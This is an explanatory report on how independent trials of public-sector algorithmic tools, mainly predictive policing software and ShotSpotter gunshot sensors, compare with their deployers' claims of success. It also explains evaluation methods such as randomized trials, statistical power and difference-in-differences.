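# Independent trials of algorithmic tools compared with their deployers' claims of success

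## What a claim of success says and how a trial tests it

Public authorities in many countries use software to help decide where police patrol, where refugees will live, which families social workers visit and whose benefit payments are reviewed. These algorithmic tools use past records to produce a forecast, score, alert or recommendation, which staff then act on or ignore. The organization that uses a tool is its deployer. The company or research group that built it is its developer, and sometimes one organization is both. Deployers usually publish figures on how well their tools work. For some tools, researchers have also used trials or other methods to estimate what the tool changed, and their results often look quite different from the deployers' figures. The same comparison matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that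 build those models also report how well they perform in use.

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a statistical model to predict property crime, and reported that more than half of the property crimes that followed happened in blocks the model had marked as high-risk. The research institute RAND evaluated a 2012 randomized trial of the model and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with the predictions than in the districts without them. Both findings can be true, because the police counted how many crimes happened in the marked blocks, while RAND tested whether using the predictions reduced crime.

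### Accuracy, use and outcome

Someone who says that a tool "works" may mean that it predicts accurately, that staff use it, or that outcomes improve because they use it. Evidence of accuracy is the easiest to get. A developer can withhold the most recent records from the model and count how many of its predictions about them came true, without changing how staff work. A backtest uses past records to estimate what the tool would have achieved had staff been using it at the time. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a tool deserves a trial, but it doesn't account for staff who override the tool or conditions that change after launch. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that places refugees in Swiss cantons and found a little under half the employment gain that an earlier backtest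 had predicted.

How people use a prediction is harder to document than its accuracy, and deployers often don't try. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a system that, from 2012 to 2023, scored Wisconsin pupils on their risk of dropping out. The state's education department maintains that the predictions can lead to interventions that keep pupils in school. But it gave schools no set guidelines on how to act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast of a student's grades won't improve them unless somebody follows it with tutoring, money or some other action.

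A model can predict where many burglaries will happen and still do little to reduce them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the blocks a model marks contain 50% of next month's burglaries, patrols cover those blocks 60% of the time, and a patrol prevents one in ten of the burglaries that would otherwise have happened while it was there. Burglaries would then fall by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. If the same patrols had instead followed an ordinary map of last month's burglaries, and that map had captured 45% of the next month's, burglaries would have fallen by 2.7%. Switching to the model would improve the reduction by only 0.3 percentage points, even though the department could truthfully report that its model captures half of all burglaries.

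Deployers who report results often use proxy outcomes, such as the number of alerts sent, matches made or arrests, to stand in for the result that matters. These are easy to count, but they can all rise while crime or fraud stays the same.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, distinguishes technical benchmarks from impact evaluation and acknowledges that there have been few impact evaluations of AI tools so far. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* sets out four levels of evaluation, beginning with whether the model behaves as its makers want, and advises funders against demanding an impact evaluation too early. That advice seems right for a prototype, but it doesn't justify the lack of an impact evaluation for a tool that has been in use for years.

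### What would have happened anyway

Claiming that a tool improved an outcome means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same people or places without the tool. Nobody can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so every evaluation method has to estimate it. The crudest method is the before-and-after comparison, which uses last year's outcome to estimate what this year's would have been without the tool.

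Suppose a city records 10,000 burglaries, buys a prediction tool, and records 9,100 the next year. The mayor announces a 9% fall and says the tool prevented 900 burglaries. Over the same year, burglary falls by 8% in similar cities that did not buy the tool. At that rate, the city would have recorded 9,200 burglaries, so the tool may have prevented about 100, or one percentage point of the fall. Even that is doubtful, because changes in burglary routinely differ between cities by more than a point for no identifiable reason.

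The two main faults of before-and-after comparisons are general trends and regression to the mean, which is easier to miss. *Implementation Science Workshop*, an article on care for patients who use hospitals very heavily, explains regression to the mean by treating any measurement as a true value plus or minus some chance variation. When a reading is extremely high, the chance part was probably near the top of its range and is unlikely to be that high again, so the next reading tends to be lower whatever anyone does in between.

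This matters because authorities tend to buy tools after a bad year. Suppose the invented city's underlying level was 9,500 burglaries and the 10,000 was partly bad luck. An 8% fall from 9,500 gives 8,740, so the 9,100 the city recorded is 360 more than it should have expected. The comparison with other cities does not correct for this and gives the wrong sign, because those cities had not just had a bad year.

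Sellers of health software make the same mistake. *Digital health tools and point solutions*, a paper on how to measure such programmes, describes a vendor that enrols patients who have just had a heart attack and then compares their costs with those of the heart-attack year. Costs fall, as they would have anyway. Crime figures are noisy enough to mislead in either direction, so a rise or fall alone doesn't show what effect a project had. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Things can only get better*, a member of the team that evaluated part of a British burglary-reduction programme reports that recorded burglary almost halved in one project area and rose by 14% in another.

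Some deployers and vendors do offer a comparison. In *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014), PredPol, which sold crime-forecasting software, reported that crime fell by 7% and 9% in the two Atlanta police zones that first received its product. Crime rose by 4% to 9% in three of the other four zones and stayed flat in the fourth. This is much better evidence than a before-and-after figure alone, because a citywide trend would have shown up in all six zones, but it doesn't show why those two zones went first. If commanders chose them because crime there had just spiked, regression to the mean would produce some of the gap. If they also sent extra officers, that would produce some of it too. The pilot was also short. Police Chief Magazine's *Predictive Policing in Action in Atlanta, Georgia* gives its length as 90 days and puts the two falls at 8% and 9%.

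### Letting chance decide

In a randomized trial, chance decides which places or cases get the tool, so the groups differ only by chance and by the tool. This is fairly easy to arrange with software. The UK government's guidance suggests randomizing who gets access, who gets it first, or, when everybody already has access, who receives encouragement and training. It also recommends that evaluators describe the comparison group clearly, and readers should look for that description. In Shreveport, for example, the control districts also ran extra patrols, guided by conventional crime maps, so the trial could only show whether the predictions worked better than the maps.

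The standard result of a trial is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned the tool, whether or not staff followed it. People who run programmes often dislike this number because it counts everyone who ignored the programme. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed data on 782 patients from a trial of a care programme in Camden, New Jersey. The team included staff of the organization behind the programme. They found that patients who participated more had fewer hospital readmissions, and argued that an intention-to-treat analysis misses such effects. They may be right, but patients who keep their appointments may also stay out of hospital for other reasons. The trial randomized only the offer of help, and patients chose whether to accept it, so analysts can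 only try to correct for those other reasons with a statistical model. The intention-to-treat effect is usually the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to buy a tool, because its own staff will also ignore the tool some of the time.

Any estimate from a trial is uncertain, and researchers usually express that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues estimated that an algorithmic recommendation raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.05 to 4.33. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but it includes effects too small to matter and effects nearly twice the estimate.

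Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. At the conventional 5% significance threshold, the smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power is roughly 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would typically stray by chance. If a trial of a burglary tool has a standard error of 5 percentage points, it can reliably detect a fall in burglary of 14% or more. A tool that cut burglary by 5% would be well worth having, but this trial would fail to detect that effect about five times in six.

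A null result from a small trial does not show that a tool fails. RAND calculated that the Shreveport trial, with six districts and seven months of data, had power of only 0.1 to 0.3, and that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the change. RAND's researchers report no significant difference, but at one point they write that the programme "did not reduce property crime", which their data cannot establish. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) more carefully says that it is difficult to conclude from this evidence how predictive policing compares with ordinary hot-spot policing. A trial in a bigger city may also have too little power. *Was the pope to blame?* reviews a trial in a large city where patrol cars covered a few small grid squares per shift, and argues that the patrols probably did reduce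 property crime across whole districts, although the trial lacked the power to confirm it. A null result does count against a tool when the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect worth paying for.

Statistically significant results from a trial with low power also tend to overstate the tool's effect. In the burglary trial with the 5-point standard error, only an estimated fall of about 10% or more would be significant. If the tool actually reduces burglary by 3%, any significant fall the trial finds will be at least three times the true effect.

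Even a large trial can produce a false success if researchers measure enough outcomes. With 20 unrelated outcomes and a tool that does nothing, the chance that at least one outcome crosses the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them before they see the results. Readers can then check whether a favorable result came from a planned test.

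### When nobody randomized

Often a trial is no longer possible because the deployer has already rolled the tool out. A quasi-experiment can still estimate the effect without randomizing, and two designs matter most for public-sector tools.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in places without the tool from the change in places with it. For the invented city, that is −9 − (−8), or −1 percentage point. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. Analysts cannot test that directly, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, ideally over several years. For the city that bought the tool after a bad year, this check would probably have cast doubt on the estimate.

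Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A*, part of its manual on evaluation, illustrates the method with a 1960 study of a merit scholarship. Winners were abler students who would have done better than losers anyway, so the researchers compared those who had only just passed the scholarship test with those who had only just failed. The same method works for risk scores. If an office investigates every family that scores 80 or above, families at 79 and 80 should be nearly alike except for the investigation. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, so it is little guide to the effect on a family that scores 98. The method also fails if staff can adjust a score to push it over the threshold.

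### Who ran the study

An independent evaluation is a study whose designers and analysts neither built, sold nor bought the tool and are free to publish. Independence comes in degrees, and four questions help to place a study:

- Who designed it? The designer picks the comparison group and the outcome, and can pick easy ones.
- Who held the data? Whoever keeps the records controls what an outsider can check.
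- Who analysed it? An analyst makes dozens of small choices, and a stake in the answer can tilt them without any dishonesty.
- Who could stop publication? Out of 40 trials of a useless tool, about one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck. If deployers can bury the other 39, the public sees a perfect record.

In Shreveport, the police built the model, ran the experiment and supplied the crime data, while RAND did the analysis with federal money. The Swiss study is not independent by the definition above. Members of the team that developed the algorithm also designed and analysed the trial, using the migration authority's records. Their funders had no part in the decision to publish.

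It is still much the stronger of the two trials. It had 2,000 cases, a plan registered before the researchers received the employment data, and outcomes taken from employers' reports. It also used blinding, which *Magenta Book Annex A* calls rarely feasible in social programmes, so the placement officers did not know which recommendations came from the algorithm. A developer's trial can therefore be more rigorous than an outsider's. A single pair of trials cannot show whether studies by interested parties tend to give more favourable results, which researchers call the evaluator effect, because the two differ in so much besides who ran them.

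## Forecasts of where crime will happen and who will be involved

Crime-forecasting software either identifies small, high-risk areas for patrols to visit or scores people on how likely they are to shoot someone or be shot. Researchers have run randomized trials of place forecasts in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia. There is less evidence on forecasts about people, partly because Chicago, which kept the best-known list, would not choose the people on it at random.

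### From past crimes to a patrol map

PredPol grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles. It became the most widely used crime-forecasting software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Its model, originally used to forecast earthquake aftershocks, assumes that a burglary temporarily makes another one nearby more likely.

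The software divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and calculates a crime rate for each:

λ = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t−tᵢ))

λ is the number of crimes per day that the model predicts for the box at time t. μ is the box's long-run crime rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records. The sum adds one term for each earlier crime in the box, and t − tᵢ is the time since that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω sets how fast the extra risk fades. Each box has its own μ, but all boxes share the same θ and ω.

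As an invented example, suppose a box has a long-run level of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. A burglary there yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.018, which nearly doubles the rate to 0.038. The boost shrinks to 0.010 after a week and 0.001 after a month. A second box with a long-run level of 0.04 and no recent crime would rank above the first even on the day after the burglary.

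Nobody can observe which burglaries triggered others, so the software estimates the probabilities. It starts with a guess at the three quantities and uses it to calculate, for each recorded crime, the probability that an earlier crime triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues describe how this became a patrol map in Los Angeles. At 4 a.m. each day the software re-estimated the model and ranked every box in a police division by λ. The top 20 boxes for each shift went onto a map, and commanders handed out printed copies at roll call.

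The maps changed less than claims of near real-time forecasting suggest. In the Southwest division, 97% of the model's boxes were still on the map the next day and 62% were still there a month later. Only 27% of the boxes that the division's crime analyst drew by hand reappeared the next day. So the model probably contributed there mainly by using long-term crime history to identify places where crime is always high.

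### Early claims for PredPol

PredPol's early publicity relied heavily on before-and-after figures. In a press release, PredPol (2013) reported a 6% fall in street violence during a three-month pilot in North Kent, England. A later release, *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities*, listed a 32% drop in burglary in Alhambra, California, and a 20% drop from one January to the next in predicted crimes in the Foothill division of Los Angeles.

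The same release presented a day without crime in Foothill in February 2014 as a success. Two years earlier, the division had recorded about 5.6 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars a day. If "crime" here means only those offenses, and they occur independently at that rate, Foothill should have about one such day a year by chance.

The 19% fall in crime that PredPol's headline gave for Atlanta was more than twice the fall in either pilot zone. The later release describes the 19% as the drop in Atlanta's crime five months after deployment but gives no comparison figure. The pilot figures published in Police Chief Magazine include comparison zones, but they compare 90 days from July with the previous 90 days, so the seasons differ. The Atlanta police then extended the software to the whole city in November 2013, which left no zones without it for comparison.

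Figures from other cities were no better supported. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), includes a table with a 40% cut in crime in marked hot spots in La Plata, Argentina, and "89% of effectiveness" in police tests in Santiago, Chile. It lists both as reported results without an evaluation. A Dutch pilot reported only its system's accuracy, with more than 30% of thefts happening in the zones the system had marked.

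### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues made a randomized comparison, but it was not independent. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, three more sat on its advisory board, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the study.

The researchers first tested accuracy, using maps that officers on patrol did not have, so that patrols could not make a correct forecast look wrong by preventing the crime. In two divisions of the Kent police, the model and a crime analyst marked the same number of boxes for the same shifts. In Southwest Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on the days when officers carried the other method's map. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the marked boxes.

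| Division | Model | Analyst | Boxes picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The paper's strongest result is that the model outperformed the analyst in all three places, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The analysts were a fairly weak comparison, though. Los Angeles analysts mostly placed boxes where crimes had occurred the week before, and in Southwest a simple count of crimes over the past seven days would have captured 2.9%, more than the analyst did. Mohler and colleagues did not compare the model with a simple count over the past year, which would have used an equally long crime history. They cite earlier work in which similar models outperformed such maps on historical data.

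The field trial covered 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the model and the analyst both produced a map. The two maps looked the same, and a random draw decided which one the officers would carry for the next 24 hours. Neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds of map. Officers had orders to spend their free time in the boxes on the map and to log when they arrived and left.

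The researchers then related the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers had spent in boxes. On model days, every 10,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 9.8 fewer crimes. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58 they would expect with no patrols in the boxes. On analyst days, the same amount of patrol was associated with 4.7 fewer crimes, which was not statistically significant. Mohler and colleagues concluded that the model's patrols reduced crime and that the analysts' patrols had no significant effect.

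These results do not show that the model's map reduced crime more than the analyst's did, even though only the model's effect was statistically significant. That conclusion would require a test of the difference between the two effects, which is 5.1 crimes per 10,000 minutes. The two estimates have standard errors of 4.3 and 5.1 and come from separate days, so the standard error of the difference is about √(4.3² + 5.1²), or 6.7. The difference is about 0.8 of its standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur more than 40% of the time if the maps worked equally well. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about eight fewer crimes per division per week with the model's map to more than three extra.

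The 7.4% is misleading as a sales figure because it compares PredPol with no patrols, and no police department was choosing between those two. The projected savings for Los Angeles were $17.3 million a year from patrols guided by the model and $8.2 million from patrols guided by the analysts. Only the difference between the two could count as a benefit of the software, and the trial could not distinguish that difference from zero.

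The trial randomly assigned the map but not the patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when few calls were coming in. On days with a lot of crime they would have had less time for the boxes, so crime and patrol time would move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody. This could make both maps look more effective than they were.

Randomization does support comparing total crime on model days with total crime on analyst days, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. Mohler and colleagues don't test this effect, but they report the counts in their accuracy tables. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 model days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 model days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the model's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on model days, give or take roughly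 six percentage points for chance variation in the counts. These results are consistent with a modest benefit of 3% or 4%, or with no benefit.

The boxes were also too small for the 7.4% reduction to come mainly from crimes prevented inside them. In Southwest, 46 crimes fell in the model's boxes on days when officers patrolled the analyst's map, and 38 on days when they patrolled the model's, a difference of eight. A reduction of 4.3 crimes a week would come to about 72 over the same 117 days, so nearly all of the prevention must have happened elsewhere in the division. A spillover eight times as large as the effect inside the boxes is hard to believe. Some spillover is plausible, since an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours, and studies of hot-spot policing have found benefits in neighbouring streets.

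### Shreveport and Philadelphia

The Shreveport police's model used past property crime, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square over the coming month. Maps showed squares above 40% in orange and squares above 60% in red. As in Los Angeles, the marked squares hardly changed from month to month. RAND's researchers rode along with officers who looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

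Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district in the three districts with the predictions and by about 24 in the three without them, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more, on a base of about 360.

The trial also tested an inconsistent police response. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares, but they never did. One command, covering two of the districts, sent out teams to question people and look for offenders with serious records, while the other concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime on the project dropped from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 in the rest, as officers fell ill, went on leave or lost interest.

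In the first four months, crime in the more active command fell by 35% relative to its control districts, which RAND found statistically significant. But RAND's researchers chose the four-month window afterwards, partly based on how crime had changed with officers' hours, and they ran 18 tests on the data. They also found that crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by similar amounts several times in the five years before the trial. By November the pattern had reversed, with crime up by about 20% in the treated districts and down by 22% in the others. The officers involved attributed the early fall, if it was real, to their focused patrols and better relations with residents rather than to the maps.

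Other people's summaries of a trial tend to omit such qualifications. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database for police forces, rates the Shreveport study as rigorous and as finding no evidence of an effect, but does not mention that the study could have detected only a very large effect.

The Philadelphia trial instead tested what officers should do with a forecast. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. The software, HunchLab, from the Philadelphia company Azavea, selected three 500-foot squares per district for each eight-hour shift. In one group, officers were only told at roll call which areas the software had selected. Another group also had a marked police car dedicated to those areas, and a third had an unmarked car. The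 control districts had no access to the software and carried on as usual. None of the authors had a financial stake in Azavea, although several worked for the Philadelphia police, including the deputy commissioner then in charge of patrols.

During the three months devoted to property crime, the districts with marked cars had 31% less of it in and around the highlighted squares than the control districts. The 95% interval runs from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. Districts with unmarked cars or roll-call announcements had slightly more crime than the control districts, as did districts with marked cars during the later three months on violent crime. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

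The interval is so wide because there was little crime to prevent. The five control districts together had only 68 property crimes in the relevant areas over the three months. If the districts with marked cars would otherwise have had about as many, a 31% reduction would mean that some 450 eight-hour shifts by a dedicated car prevented about 21 crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that percentages exaggerate differences when there are so few crimes.

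Even a clear gain would have been hard to credit to the forecasts, because the control districts lacked both the software and the dedicated car. A visible patrol car may well deter thieves wherever a department sends it. The researchers say they did not set out to evaluate the software. They also put it at a disadvantage by making it mark three squares in every district, however quiet, and shuffle its top choices slightly. They added the shuffling because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring.

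### Evidence without randomization

The most encouraging study of crime prediction examined KeyCrime, a rather different tool used in Milan. The software compares the details of commercial robberies, groups those that look like the work of the same offenders, and predicts where and when those offenders will strike next. Two national police forces share the city and rotate the areas they cover, but only one had the software. The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni used this rotation as a natural experiment because it meant the two forces handled similar robberies.

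The force with KeyCrime solved more of the robberies. Its advantage appeared in later robberies by the same offenders but not in their first, as one would expect if the software helped, because it needs data from earlier robberies in a series. The outcome measured was robberies solved, although catching a serial robber presumably also prevents the next robbery. KeyCrime also gives police a particular offender to wait for, which is much more to act on than an area where a crime might happen during the month.

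German police forces tried PRECOBS, which looks for burglaries that seem professional and marks the surrounding streets for the following days, on the theory that burglars soon return to neighbourhoods where they have succeeded. ITU's table lists an evaluation in Baden-Württemberg by a Max Planck Institute and describes the effects on burglary as moderate. Burglary was falling across Germany in those years, and a moderate effect is difficult to separate from that trend without random assignment.

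The Los Angeles police department's inspector general reviewed PredPol in 2019 and found too little data to show that it had reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute. The department had begun its own randomized trial of the software more than seven years earlier. The department stopped using PredPol in 2020.

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the news outlet The Markup, examined 23,631 of the predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction named a place, a shift and a type of crime. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported, a success rate below half a percent.

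That figure exaggerates how badly the software performed. The software issued 80 predictions a day in a town that recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in ten months, or about one a day. If each crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that the boxes captured 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%. This is the measure closest to the one used in the Los Angeles trial, and the share is higher than the model's there. The comparison is loose because the journalists drew generous boxes, 600 feet across, and because the result depends on how much of the town the boxes covered. They considered the 10% less useful than the success rate, since the software is supposed to tell an officer where to go. That view is reasonable, because an officer who waited in a marked box for an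 entire shift would have met the predicted crime less than once in 200 shifts.

Plainfield's records are more damaging because they suggest that officers hardly used the tool. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 places it marked, and officials said those visits were coincidences. The town had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. The company's website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant who wrote that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the marked places and added, "I love our successes." But a captain in the same department told The Markup that he did not believe they had used it "that often, if at all."

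### Chicago's list of people

The Chicago police and the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the Strategic Subject List together, with federal money. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for RAND. That version scored people with arrest records using only two counts. The first was how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims. The second was how many later victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. The model gave recent links more weight, and the estimated risk of being killed rose more and more steeply as links accumulated. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times the ordinary risk, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

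In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people. The list was supposed to contain the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or above, but headquarters staff added and removed names at their discretion. Commanders received almost no instruction on how to use it. At more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it, by visiting them at home or stopping them when they happened to see them.

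The department would not randomize, so Saunders and colleagues looked for similar people who were not on the list. Some were available because headquarters had used its discretion to leave off some people with high scores. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, sex, race, arrest history and earlier contact with the police. This method is weaker than a randomized trial because the comparison would be biased if headquarters staff picked names using information that was not in the records.

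Over the following year, people on the list were about as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide, but 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The size of that ratio is unreliable because it is based on nine arrests, its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7, and it was one of five outcomes the researchers tested.

The extra arrests have at least two possible explanations. Police attention might have provoked more violence, or the police might have started looking for suspects on the list whenever there was a shooting. Saunders and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the department told them it used the list this way and they saw no sign of a surge in violence. Not everyone who is arrested is guilty, so the study cannot show whether the police were catching more of the people responsible.

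Chicago's homicides were already falling before the list came in, and the list had no visible effect on top of that, so a before-and-after comparison of the city-wide figures can mislead. When the researchers modelled monthly homicides, they found a statistically significant drop of about four a month from the time the list came in. They then reran the analysis with false starting dates. A start date of February 2013, before the list existed, produced a drop of more than six a month.

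The Chicago list could hardly have had much effect on the city's homicides, because only three of the 405 people killed in the year after it came out were on it. Even if the police had protected everyone listed, they would have prevented fewer than 1% of the killings. The people on the list were still in real danger, with a death rate more than 200 times that of Chicagoans without a criminal record.

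The developers improved the model and later reported that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This figure measures the model's accuracy, but police use of the list could have inflated it. Later versions predicted whether somebody would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, and the police identify offenders mostly through arrests. If officers check the list for suspects after a shooting, they make some arrests because of the list, and those arrests then count as correct predictions.

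The scores spread well beyond the original 426 people. By 2016 more than 280,000 Chicagoans had a score high enough to attract the department's attention, according to the R Street Institute. The Daily Herald reported that scores appeared in arrest records and that police used them to help choose people for targeted busts. It also reported that the list included people who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession. The department ended the programme in 2019, as its federal grant ran out. The Chicago Office of Inspector General, in *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models*, put the cost at $3.8 million in grants over ten years and criticized unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls.

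From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, repeatedly sent deputies, often at night, to visit people whom an algorithm had listed as likely offenders, some of them children. In a 2024 lawsuit settlement, the office admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme for good.

### When the prediction leads to an offer of help

READI Chicago used a similar prediction for a different purpose. The programme offered men at very high risk of gun violence a paid job together with cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change the thinking behind their reactions. An algorithm using police records identified some of the men, and outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods recommended others. The men who received the offer were then chosen at random.

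The trial's main outcome, an index of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides, one part of the index, fell by a lot, but the drop was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Men whom outreach workers had recommended did much better, with fewer arrests for shootings and fewer injuries from them. The researchers had planned to look at this group separately, which makes the finding more credible than Shreveport's four good months.

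The algorithm's contribution is unclear. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, was already at high risk, so the trial measured the effect of offering people help, not the effect of the method used to choose them. The better results among men chosen by outreach workers may mean that those workers could tell who was ready to accept help, which records of arrests and injuries would not show.

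Focused deterrence, in which police warn high-risk people directly and offer them social services, has a stronger record. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence, and presents the approach as a good example of person-based prediction. But Saunders and colleagues point out that the police and community groups in those programmes picked people by hand. The programmes' success therefore supports concentrating on a few high-risk people, but it is not evidence that software chooses them better.

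### What police still use

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. SoundThinking had acquired HunchLab in 2018, so the Philadelphia trial, which used a constrained 2015 version of HunchLab, is the closest there is to a test of what SoundThinking sells. Ratcliffe and colleagues could not establish which variables had driven the forecasts, because the log files were no longer available after the HunchLab sale.

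Some police departments use risk terrain modelling, a method from Rutgers University that maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant lots to find places where crime is likely. The R Street Institute reports that evaluations in several American cities found less crime where the authorities acted on these maps. In Newark, a housing organization used such a map to decide which vacant lots to build on first. New York's police have a tool, Patternizr, that links burglaries and robberies that may share an offender, but it does not forecast crime.

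Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals.

Research lags behind the products. According to the R Street Institute, a 2024 review of place-based forecasting screened 161 studies and found six randomized field trials that checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere. Participants at a 2025 National Academies workshop were still asking for rigorous, independent studies of whether the commercial tools work.

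## Gunshot sensors and live facial recognition

SoundThinking, the company that took on PredPol's customers, is best known for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police want to find. Both tools send officers to something that may be happening now, rather than making forecasts. Even so, ShotSpotter's alerts can be hard to check, because officers often can't tell whether a bang was a gunshot. The published figures for both tools usually cover only alerts or arrests, which are proxies for safer streets.

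### From a bang to a police car

The sound of a gunshot reaches the nearest sensor first. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if sensor A picks up a bang half a second before sensor B, the gun was about 170 metres closer to A:

d_B − d_A = c(t_B − t_A)

Here d is the distance from the gun to each sensor, t is the time the sound arrives there, and c is the speed of sound. The points that satisfy this equation form a curve on the map. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the gun should be near a point where the two cross. Further sensors help average out errors, some of which come from echoes. If a building blocks the direct path and the sound reaches one sensor a tenth of a second late, the calculated difference in distance is off by 34 metres.

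Software then filters out sounds that are probably not gunfire. Company employees check whether the rest match the typical pattern of gunfire and either publish or dismiss each incident, according to Edgeworth Analytics' *Shotspotter 2022 Accuracy Study* (2022). The company aims to alert the police within 60 seconds of the shot. Officers drive to the spot and look for victims, witnesses and spent cartridge cases.

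### What 97% accuracy counts

The company then called ShotSpotter claimed on its website 97% accuracy across all its customers over two years, including a false positive rate of 0.5%. It counts an alert for gunfire that did not happen as a false positive only if a police department reports a possible error and the company agrees that it was one. Critics at the University of Michigan (2022) were therefore not quite right to object that the 97% figure ignores false positives altogether.

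Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts. Officers find cartridge cases or a victim at 100 of them, establish that five were fireworks, and find nothing at the other 895. If the city reports only those five as errors, the false positive rate is 0.5%, and the 895 count as correct although nobody knows what made the noise.

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth, a consultancy, to audit its accuracy claim. A later audit, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, put accuracy at 97.69%. These audits started from the company's own data on errors, so they could confirm its calculations but not whether the alerts were correct. Some departments may seldom report mistakes, but Edgeworth Analytics found that the accuracy rate did not seem to depend on how readily clients reported them. That finding doesn't account for errors that departments have no way of discovering.

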